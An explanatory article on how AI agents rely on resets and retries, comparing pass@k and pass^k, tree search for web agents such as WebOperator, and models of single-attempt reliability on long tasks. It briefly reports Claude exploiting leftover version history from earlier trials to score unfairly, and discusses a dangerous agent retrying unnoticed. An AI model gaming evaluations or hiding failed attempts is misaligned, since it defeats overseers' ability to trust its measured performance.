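# Irreversible actions and the limits of trial and error for AI agents

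## What is generate-and-test, and what does it need from the environment?

Generate-and-test is a method of solving problems by producing many candidate answers, checking them, and keeping one that passes. A person who tries every key on a ring is using it. Many AI systems use it too, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly and a wrong answer does no harm. The method is harder to apply when an attempt changes something, as when an agent emails the wrong customer and can't unsend the message. AI agents now send emails, move money and change records, which raises the question of how much of the ability they show in tests carries over to situations where they can't undo a mistake.

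An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query databases or buy things, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's instructions mid-task, reserves the word "agent" for systems that carry out plans of several steps with observable side effects. An agent works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, the software around it (the harness) executes the action, and the result goes back into the model's input. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. A sandbox is a test environment that its operators can copy or reset, and nothing that happens in it affects anything outside.

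### A coding example

Suppose a program has a bug and one of its automated tests fails. An agent reads the code and writes a patch, a small change meant to fix the bug. Language models choose their words partly at random, so ten runs will usually give several different patches. The harness applies each patch to a separate copy of the program and runs the tests. It discards any patch that doesn't make the original failing test pass or that breaks a test that used to pass. If one patch remains, the bug counts as fixed, and the other nine attempts have used only some computing time.

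Working systems use much the same method. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) surveys the systems entered in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. One entry, W&B Programmer O1, generated five candidate patches at once for each bug and scored 64.6% on the benchmark's Verified version. Others combined several language models to get more varied candidates. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent in production use that starts from a failing test. The agent's patches are checked by the tests, an automatic inspection of the code, and a language model acting as judge. A human engineer then reviews any patch that passes.

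Best-of-N means running N complete attempts and then choosing one. Tree search relies on backtracking, in which an agent returns to an earlier point in an attempt and tries a different branch. Best-of-N needs N clones of the starting state, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*, whereas tree search needs a way to return to any state along the path.

### Three requirements

Generate-and-test needs a generator that is sometimes right, a verifier that can tell, and failed attempts that cost little and leave no trace.

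If the generator is never right, sampling more from it achieves nothing. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave 102 block-stacking puzzles to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In one arm, the model wrote a complete plan, a separate program checked it, and the model started afresh after each failure until three minutes had passed. It solved 63.7% of the puzzles, with a median of 2 attempts on those it solved and 15 on those it failed.

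The verifier, which determines whether a candidate is good, can be a test suite, a proof checker, a model acting as judge, or the world itself. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tree search with language models, reports that search commonly brings gains of 10–40% over a single straightforward answer in domains with reliable final checks, such as mathematics and code. Open-ended writing gains little. When a judge's scores track correctness only weakly, more search can make results worse, because it also turns up more wrong answers that happen to score well.

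How easily an agent can undo a failed attempt depends on what it has changed. In early text-only tasks, backtracking took almost no effort because, as Dong and colleagues note, the agent just cut the end off its transcript. A coding agent deletes files and installs packages, and cutting the transcript does not restore a deleted file. Traces of earlier attempts can also help later ones and inflate their scores. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

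The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), drew up a similar list for training. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient (it permits many attempts) and rewardable (each attempt can be scored automatically). Under the first two conditions, a failed attempt does little harm because the model can start over and try again.

Generate-and-test needs an environment where failed attempts do little harm. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with a reasonable amount of time, money or effort. When actions are irreversible, an agent with a good generator and a good verifier may still be unable to use them in the ordinary way, because the first wrong candidate does its damage before the verifier rejects it.

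### Counting successes: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The same agent can score very well or very badly depending on how its attempts are counted. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and assume the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance that the next succeeds.

- pass@1 is the chance of success when the agent has only one attempt, also called first-attempt reliability: pass@1 = p.
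- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed: pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds half the time and makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024, so pass@10 is 99.9%. The chance that all ten succeed is the same, so pass^10 is 0.1%.

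In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate pass^k and pass@k from repeated trials. If c out of n trials succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the share of groups of k trials that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With two successes in four trials, the estimates are 1/6 for pass^2 and 5/6 for pass@2. Using the observed success rate of 50% as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give only 3/4 for pass@2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, states that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

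A worse error is to put a benchmark's average score into the formulas, which hold for one task with its own p. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with twenty attempts per task. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with openly available weights, succeeded in 51.70% of single attempts. The formulas predict from that average a pass@20 of practically 100% and a pass^20 of about two in a million, but the measured figures were 89.35% and 10.93%. They differ from the predictions because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, then pass@1, pass@20 and pass^20 are all exactly 50%, and retries don't help. Claude Opus 5's results were somewhat like this. It succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.53%,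 far higher than the formula would predict.

Pass@k suits work in a sandbox with a trustworthy verifier, because one success is enough and failed attempts can be discarded. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, make the same distinction. They use pass@k for discovering solutions where good checks exist and pass^k for work that demands consistency. For a deployed agent, pass@1 is the chance that a single job succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that k such jobs all succeed.

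*Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) is harsher. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and illustrates it with a twenty-sided die. If one face counts as a success, each roll succeeds 5% of the time, but pass@100 is 99.4%. He makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human waiting on the result. That exception covers much of automated mathematics and programming, so "mostly" is probably too strong there. It fits industrial work much better. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance, uses pass^k on the grounds that random retries are impractical in operation, and by default it reports the result for one attempt.

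### Four kinds of access to an environment

The number of attempts an agent gets depends on its access to the environment. It may be able to copy the environment at will, reset it to the start, or undo part of what it did, or it may get only one run.

The clearest case of copying at will is a proof checker, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A rejected proof changes nothing. A software repository in a sandbox comes close, though copying the code alone is not enough. *Returning to Development States* (2026), a study of search by coding agents, saves the whole sandbox, including installed packages, running processes and databases, because an agent's progress may lie in any of them. The system that Dong and colleagues built returns a sandbox to an earlier state in about 2 milliseconds on average. A cruder method they tested, which copies the files back and repeats the agent's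 earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds.

An agent that can only reset its environment can start again but cannot jump back to the middle of a run. The planning simulator that Göbel and colleagues built works this way, as do many games and benchmark environments. To get back to step 30, the agent has to repeat the first 29 steps, which works only if the environment responds identically each time. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to repair agents' failed runs, confirmed that three common test environments do. The study also includes tasks with a trap, a state from which no further action can succeed. In a resettable environment, a trap ends one attempt, and the experimenter can replay the run up to the step before it.

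A live website allows partial undoing. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, and an agent may meet all of them on one site:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a page, change nothing.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when the agent sets an option and then unsets it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse but do have a tolerable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email.
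- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup, have no remedy at an acceptable price.

An agent's operator can copy the agent's local environment to try several actions in parallel, but does not control the remote services the agent uses. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's state, can split local files and processes into parallel branches, but it can branch a remote service only if that service supports it. An airline has little reason to keep ten versions of its bookings so that an agent can try ten itineraries.

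A physical laboratory is mostly an environment that an agent cannot reset. A chemist can repeat an experiment with fresh material, which is close to a reset when the test is routine and the samples are cheap. But repeating the experiment does not recover the used sample or the week spent on it, or repair a damaged instrument.

An environment can also move from one of these groups to another. For example, developers can build a copy of a website and have the agent practice on that. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), says to do this without exception, because an agent explores during training and with a real delete button it could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." An environment can just as easily move the other way. A repository is copyable until the agent releases the new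 version to customers.

### The sceptical argument

These distinctions make it possible to state a common doubt about AI agents exactly:

1. The successes that AI systems reach by sampling many attempts depend on resets.
2. The world outside the sandbox offers few resets.
3. Therefore sandbox scores overstate what an agent can do outside.
4. Therefore a dangerous autonomous agent would need a first-attempt reliability that it lacks.

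Developers of search methods grant much of premise 1. *HyperMCTS* (2026), which presents a tree-search method for agents, lists among its limitations that the environment must support reversible actions, restoration or replay. This is realistic for filling a shopping cart or revising a travel plan, but according to the paper, actions with lasting outside effects would require a simulator or some other way to evaluate alternatives. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, finds that many current frameworks also rely on undoing actions. It names emails, financial trades and medication as cases where undoing fails. This gives premise 2 some support, but three examples don't show how common such actions are.

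Premise 1 is weaker for resets during training. Wei and colleagues distinguish a reward that guides only one search from one that permanently changes the model's parameters. An agent that practised with thousands of resets keeps what it learned when it can no longer reset. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in their resettable sandbox, and its single-attempt success rate on their benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

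Whether premise 3 follows depends on how the score was measured. A high pass@100 is weak evidence that a single live attempt will succeed. A true pass@1 already assumes one attempt, so losing retries doesn't lower it, although the live environment may differ from the sandbox in other ways. Some scores fall in between. W&B Programmer O1's 64.6% looks like a first-attempt figure, but the system chose from five candidates for each bug.

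Premise 4 contains two claims, that a dangerous agent would get only one try and that its first tries are too unreliable. The first claim depends on what would happen after a failure, since an agent can try again if nobody notices its failed attempt. The second depends on how reliably the agent can complete long tasks, where a small chance of error at each step compounds.

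## What happens to search agents when they cannot go back?

Tree search depends on returning to an earlier state more than any other way AI agents use generate-and-test. Web agents began using it in 2024, in sandboxes where going back was easy. Researchers have since had to work out how a search should handle irreversible actions.

### Tree search on a website

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) presented the first tree search that improved language-model agents on realistic web tasks. Its best agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later systems kept much of the search procedure.

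Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest red kettle in an online shop. The search starts from the shop's home page and repeats these steps:

1. Take the most promising page from a queue of pages that the agent has reached but not yet examined.
2. Score the page. GPT-4o receives the task and the screenshots so far, and judges whether the task is complete (1), incomplete but on track (0.5) or failing (0). The score is the average of 20 such judgements.
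3. If the score passes a threshold, or if the search has already examined 20 pages, stop and go to the best page found.
4. Otherwise, ask the model for up to five plausible next actions, such as clicking a link or typing into the search box.
5. Carry out each action and add the page it leads to to the queue.
6. Return to whichever page now ranks highest.

Steps 5 and 6 include unstated resets. To try five actions from one page, the agent has to be on that page five times. The browser's back button may lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so Koh and colleagues instead reset the sandbox to its start and replayed the actions that had led to the page. They could do this because their benchmarks, WebArena and its visual extension, VisualWebArena, use privately hosted copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites, where the researchers assume that the same actions always lead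 to the same pages. Customers can't reset a real shop. If the agent orders the wrong kettle in one branch of the search, the order stands while it explores the next branch.

In the sandbox, search raised the GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 32.0% when it could examine 5 pages before each commitment, and 37.0% when it could examine 20. The success rate reached 43.5% when the benchmark's own scoring replaced GPT-4o's judgements, so those judgements also limited how much search helped.

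Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed version would have to keep destructive actions out of the search. They suggest a classifier that recognises such actions, hand-written rules for known sites, or a world model that lets the search run in simulation, which WebDreamer later used. The first two suggestions can't cover the whole task, because buying the kettle is itself a destructive action. A search that excludes it can find the way to the checkout, but the agent must then place the order correctly on its first attempt.

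Other web agents use Monte Carlo tree search, which needs even more returns. It chooses among actions by a formula that *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* sets out. In state s, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of the action, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has picked the action there, and c is a constant that sets how much the search favours rarely picked actions. The second term grows each time the search visits the state without picking the action. The formula depends on many visits to the same state. After a single visit, ln N(s) is zero, so the second term vanishes and Q is based on one observation.

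### WebOperator and points of no return

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) designed a tree search for websites where some actions cannot be undone. They compared five earlier tree-search web agents, including the one from 2024, and found that none handled destructive actions separately.

WebOperator divides a website's state into two parts. Temporary state is what the browser is showing, such as open tabs, an expanded menu or the scroll position. Persistent state is the data on the site's server, plus cookies and other stored browser data. An action is safe if it changes only temporary state and destructive if it changes persistent state.

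WebOperator scores an action before performing it. A language model first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then estimates how far each proposed action would advance them. WebOperator can therefore rank several buttons without clicking any, whereas the 2024 agent had to click a button to score the page it led to. WebOperator also generally tries safe actions before destructive ones.

WebOperator uses a few simple rules to tell them apart before execution. It flags button clicks and presses of the Enter key as potentially destructive, except for buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It treats links, scrolling and tab changes as safe. If the user isn't logged in, it flags nothing, which seems risky on a live site, where a visitor without an account can often still submit a form.

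After an action is executed, WebOperator looks at the requests the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally just fetches data. A POST, PUT, DELETE or PATCH request usually changes something, so WebOperator counts the action as destructive. Only about 37% of the actions flagged beforehand turned out to be destructive by this test. A false alarm does limited harm, since the agent only delays a harmless click. Missed destructive actions matter more, and the 37% figure doesn't measure them. The check after execution can find a miss, but only once the action has happened.

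The test also measures something slightly different from irreversibility, because it counts an action as "destructive" if it changes stored data, whether or not the change can be undone. For example, adding a kettle to a shopping cart typically sends a POST request, but the customer can take the kettle out again.

Once WebOperator has confirmed a destructive action, it re-roots its search tree. It marks every earlier state as invalid, makes the current page the new starting point and searches from there. The agent gives up the branches it had been saving, because the pages they start from may no longer exist in the same form. Re-rooting stops the agent from acting on an outdated picture of the site, but it doesn't repair anything the action changed.

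The agent can still backtrack between destructive actions, and WebOperator does this without resetting the site. It opens the nearest checkpoint, a page that has its own web address and stays the same when refreshed, and repeats only the clicks and typing needed to get from there to the page it wants. It does this in a second browser tab, compares each page with a stored copy, and abandons the attempt if they no longer match. Dihan and colleagues call this speculative backtracking. The second tab protects the page the agent was on, but both tabs act on the same account, so a purchase made in either tab affects both.

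### How much the safeguards contributed

WebOperator succeeded on 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o. About 40% of those successes involved at least one backtrack, and fewer than 3% involved five or more. The best earlier tree-search agent with the same model had reached 37.2%. But search may not explain most of that lead, because ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, had reached 53.0%.

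In a separate experiment on 155 WebArena tasks, Dihan and colleagues started with a simple agent and added one component at a time. The table shows their results as numbers of tasks, converted from their percentages.

| Version of the agent | Success rate | Tasks solved, of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed action per step | 47.74% | 74 |
| Adding a filter for impossible and invalid actions | 53.55% | 83 |
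| Adding several varied proposals per step, without search | 54.84% | 85 |
| Adding plain tree search | 51.61% | 80 |
| Adding destructive-action handling and checkpoints | 51.61% | 80 |
| Adding the action-selection rule | 58.71% | 91 |
| Adding speculative backtracking | 60.00% | 93 |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. Adding destructive-action handling, the most distinctive part of the design, did not change the total. Among the search steps in the table, the largest gain came with the selection rule, which decides what to try first. That rule uses the distinction between safe and destructive actions, so the distinction may still have helped indirectly.

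These differences are small. At a success rate near 55%, the standard error for 155 tasks is about 4 percentage points, or 6 tasks. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that figure suggests because all versions were tested on the same tasks. Still, the five-task drop with plain tree search is only weak evidence that it does harm, and the two-task gain with speculative backtracking is hardly evidence that it helps.

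The results for individual sites are another reason for caution. When the researchers added destructive-action handling and checkpoints, the agent solved four more tasks on the forum and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so the destructive-action handling can't have caused the loss there. Either the checkpoints caused it, or the results vary by several tasks by chance.

WebArena is also poorly suited to testing such safeguards because it is a resettable simulator. Its evaluators check whether the agent completed the task. An agent that deletes the wrong item fails one task, but the deletion has no lasting effect. The benchmark can show that ordering actions carefully finds more solutions, but it provides little evidence of how much damage the agent would have done outside the simulator.

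Dihan and colleagues tested WebOperator on live websites, using 129 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark. It succeeded on 63.57% of them, against 48.84% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. This is some evidence that search can work outside a sandbox. But most of the sites were for looking things up, including Wolfram Alpha, Google Search and the Cambridge Dictionary, and an agent changes almost nothing by using them. Dihan and colleagues concede that speculative backtracking may always fail on pages that change constantly, in which case the agent proceeds one step at a time like any other agent.

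### Running the whole task several times

Best-of-N avoids backtracking. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse, keyboard and code. The system starts the same task up to ten times, each in its own virtual machine, and lets every run finish. A model then compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a short narrative of what changed in each run. A second model reads all the narratives together and picks one run.

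On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, a single GPT-5 run succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, and choosing among ten runs raised this to 69.9%. The weaker GPT-5 Mini gained more, from 49.8% to 60.2%. Choosing among five GPT-5 runs and five Claude Opus 4.5 runs gave 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.36%.

Much of the gain depended on the judge. When a different judge scored each of GPT-5 Mini's ten runs separately and picked the one with the highest score, the success rate was 50.4%, barely better than with one run. Even the better judge sometimes passed over a successful run. In a test with four runs per task, two by GPT-5 and two by Opus 4.5, at least one run succeeded on 79.1% of the tasks, but the judge's choices succeeded on 71.6%. Some of its errors came from missing small visual details, such as a minus sign.

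Virtual machines supply the identical starting states that best-of-N needs, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that runs on separate machines may still interfere with each other through email, cloud storage or shopping carts. If ten copies of an agent try to buy a kettle through one customer account, the customer may get ten kettles, because the judge picks the best run only after the purchases are made. The experiment mostly avoided this problem by following the common practice of leaving out eight OSWorld tasks that needed a Google Drive login.

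Koh and colleagues had raised a similar objection to choosing among complete runs. A judge can assess a complete run only after the agent has taken every action in it, whereas a tree search can stop before a dangerous step. In their comparison, choosing among complete runs levelled off at about 30% success, while their full tree search reached 37.0%.

A more modest version of best-of-N needs no copies. At each step the model proposes several actions, a judge picks one, and the agent performs only that one. GTA1, which works this way, scored 63.4% on OSWorld with GPT-5. The newer agent scored about the same in a single run and 69.9% with ten complete runs, though the comparison is rough because the two systems differ in other ways. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that stepwise choice is weaker because it commits the agent to one plan. The judge can improve the next action, but by the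 time the chosen route proves hard, an easier one may be out of reach.

### Recovering without a reset

Several newer frameworks let an agent correct itself during a task. In *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the one-pass issue, in which an agent normally adds every thought to its transcript, right or wrong, and later steps build on the wrong ones. They add a second model that examines each action and triggers a rollback when it finds a mistake. They report significant improvements on three benchmarks.

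A rollback can correct a mistake that exists only in the agent's transcript, which is part of what Zhai and colleagues call its epistemic state, but it can't reverse a change the agent has already made outside the transcript. If the agent orders a kettle because it wrongly believes that kettle is the cheapest, a rollback can correct the belief, but the order still has to be cancelled. Tools for undoing actions in deployed systems have to be built separately.

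Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *ReAcTree* that planners based on tree search typically assume actions can be reversed in a simulator, which is rarely realistic for robots because they cannot undo actions such as slicing an apple. *ReAcTree* replaces the search over actions with a tree of subgoals. If the agent fails at one subgoal, a "fallback" node gives it another way to reach the same goal, starting from the situation the failure left behind.

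The agent is still trying again, but without going back. On 100 simulated household tasks, an agent based on the Qwen 2.5 72B model completed 48% with the subgoal tree and 26% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A shared memory of where objects were raised these figures to 61% and 31%. Tree-Planner, which samples up to 50 plans and merges them into a tree of actions, completed 9%. Most of the subgoal tree's gain may come from dividing a long task into shorter ones. A fallback can help when the milk isn't in the fridge, but not after the agent has spilled the last of it.

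All these designs have the same limitation: an agent can explore by acting only if it can return to its earlier state. One answer is to test plans before acting on them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) warn against using language models as autonomous planners. They would have the model propose plans and external checkers examine them before the agent acts. The agent can then reject many bad plans without carrying any of them out, provided that the checker has an accurate description of what each action does.

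*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) argues that, given enough budget, acting is never harder than planning in advance, because an agent that can act is free to read the task description, make a complete plan and then carry it out. If an agent does worse when it acts, the fault therefore lies with the agent. The paper finds little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures give language models real competence at planning.

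The argument is sound for puzzles that come with a full description. An online shop comes without one, so an agent has to look around before it can plan, but looking around a website rarely changes anything. The lack of a full description therefore matters most when the agent can learn what an action does only by performing it, as with an unfamiliar button or an untested chemical reaction.

### Search or a single pass in late 2026?

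The experiments above allow a rough estimate of what an agent loses without search. Each row gives one system's scores with and without search, and the last column divides the first by the second.

| Agent and benchmark | Without search | With search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, Llama-3-70B, VisualWebArena | 7.6% | 16.7% | 46% |
| Koh and colleagues, GPT-4o, VisualWebArena | 18.9% | 26.4% | 72% |
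| Koh and colleagues, GPT-4o, WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% | 78% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini, OSWorld, ten runs | 49.8% | 60.2% | 83% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5, OSWorld, ten runs | 62.6% | 69.9% | 90% |
| Dihan and colleagues, GPT-4o, 155 WebArena tasks | 54.84% | 60.00% | 91% |

Without search, all the agents except the weakest model kept roughly three quarters or more of their success rate. The stronger agents kept more, partly because an agent that already succeeds 63% of the time has less to gain from search. For web and desktop tasks like these, the claim that success depends on resets at the time of use looks too strong. However, the scores without search also come from sandboxes, and they don't count the harm done by failed runs.

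Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading commercial agents of late 2026 run a search around the model. Search is expensive, which gives their developers a reason to avoid it. The 2024 tree search could use up to 20 times as many model calls as an ordinary agent, and each desktop run with GPT-5 cost roughly $0.72, so ten runs cost about $7.20.

Open research has been moving towards training models to do better in one pass. *SCALECUA* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to operate a computer, using reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 41.8% to 68.7%, close to what GPT-5 had reached with ten runs and a judge. The 68.7% figure appears to describe single runs, because the paper reports the spread across four independent passes on a second benchmark. *OS-Wizard* (2026) has agents explore specialised software to collect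 training examples. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the full collection rather than 10,000 examples raised its score on a benchmark of scientific software by 27.6 percentage points.

Training doesn't automatically teach an agent to turn back. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that small trained agents in a simulated shop rarely moved to the next page of results, went back or returned to the home page. Such moves made up between 0% and about 1% of their actions. The agents bought the first acceptable item instead. They had learned from expert demonstrations, which leave out the detours the experts no longer needed, and reinforcement learning couldn't reward behavior the agents almost never tried.

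To teach this habit, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4o solve the tasks while recording its history as a tree, with notes on dead ends and items worth returning to. They kept the successful attempts, favouring short ones, and trained smaller models on them. In a second stage, they took moments from these attempts and compared the smaller model's proposed move with GPT-4o's. They played the task to the end several times from each move and trained the model to prefer the one that led to better results. The trained models performed about 10–15% better on average than competing methods. The trained agent goes back through the shop's own links, so it needs no reset when it shops. The second stage of training did need resets, because it replayed the task repeatedly from the same moment.

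## How reliable is a single attempt at a long task?

To complete a long task in a single attempt, an agent has to get through every step. A job that takes a person a day can involve hundreds of commands, edits and lookups, so even a small chance of error at each step might make failure almost certain.

### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument well known in talks in 2023. He was discussing chatbots, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

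(1 − e)^n

The same formula applies to an agent's actions. With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of at most about one in 100,000 steps.

The arithmetic is right, but LeCun's pessimism about long outputs also depends on two assumptions. He assumes that errors are independent, so each step carries the same risk whatever happened earlier, and that a single error ruins everything after it. The second assumption matters more. An agent that deletes the wrong line of code can see a test fail and put the line back. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time.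 If it repairs 99%, it completes the task 90% of the time.

So the exponent should count only the steps where an error is fatal. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 steps are irreversible and the agent repairs every mistake it makes on the other 980. It then succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. For such an agent, the number of irreversible steps matters far more than the length of the task.

Agents recover from some of their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read transcripts of failed runs by an older and a newer model. The newer one was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one was more inclined to repeat actions that had already failed. Both models are now old. Many of WebOperator's successful runs also included a wrong turn that the agent backed out of. In one experiment,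 however, agents chose among more than four thousand functions, some of which suddenly stopped working. The agents could often identify the right function, but when it broke they often failed to look for another route, although the experimenters had made sure that one existed.

LeCun's version of the argument, which is about tokens, has not held up well. Models now reason for many thousands of tokens, correct their mistakes along the way and reach right answers. If even one token in 1,000 introduced an error that the model couldn't correct, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts.

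Estimates of the success rate that assume independent errors can be too high or too low. An agent that misreads its instructions at step 3, for example, may get most of the later steps wrong. For a given average error rate, bunching errors together in this way leaves more runs with no errors at all. An agent that misunderstands one task in ten and carries out the rest perfectly can have a high average error rate per step and still succeed 90% of the time.

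### Ord's constant-hazard model

Counting steps is awkward because a "step" can be a keystroke or an afternoon's work. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its researchers run an agent on many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

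Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. The hazard is the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of human working time, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard is constant, success decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is

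S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, solve the formula for t:

t = h · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 99%, this gives about h/69, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

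The model is LeCun's formula in continuous form, with a task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. Ord took its good fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also used it to estimate when higher reliability would arrive. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons instead double every 3.6 months, as reported more recently, the delay would be about 22 months.

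### How well the model fits

Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one fewer parameter. Data on single models allow a stricter check. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. The table applies that ratio to three models, the first two of which are now mainly of historical interest. The 25-minute figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which relays METR's results.

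| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

All three models did worse at the 80% level than Ord's formula predicts, and Opus 4.6 did much worse. The Opus 4.6 figures date from February 2026. METR later fixed an error that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%, according to its note on modelling choices (METR, 2026). Even if the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 were 20% shorter, a constant hazard would put its 80% horizon above three and a half hours.

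Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he accepted another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve fits better than the constant-hazard model. The Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), adds a second parameter, k. When k is 1, the hazard is constant, and when k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with a falling hazard does better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and worse on short ones.

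This makes a large difference to the high-reliability figures, as a calculation for an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon shows:

| Required chance of success | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min |
| 90% | 1 h 13 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 min | 25 seconds |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds | half a second |

Half a second of human work is too short to be a meaningful task, and at that end of the table the formula extrapolates far beyond its data. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

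Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the risk per human minute can't be constant across the whole range.

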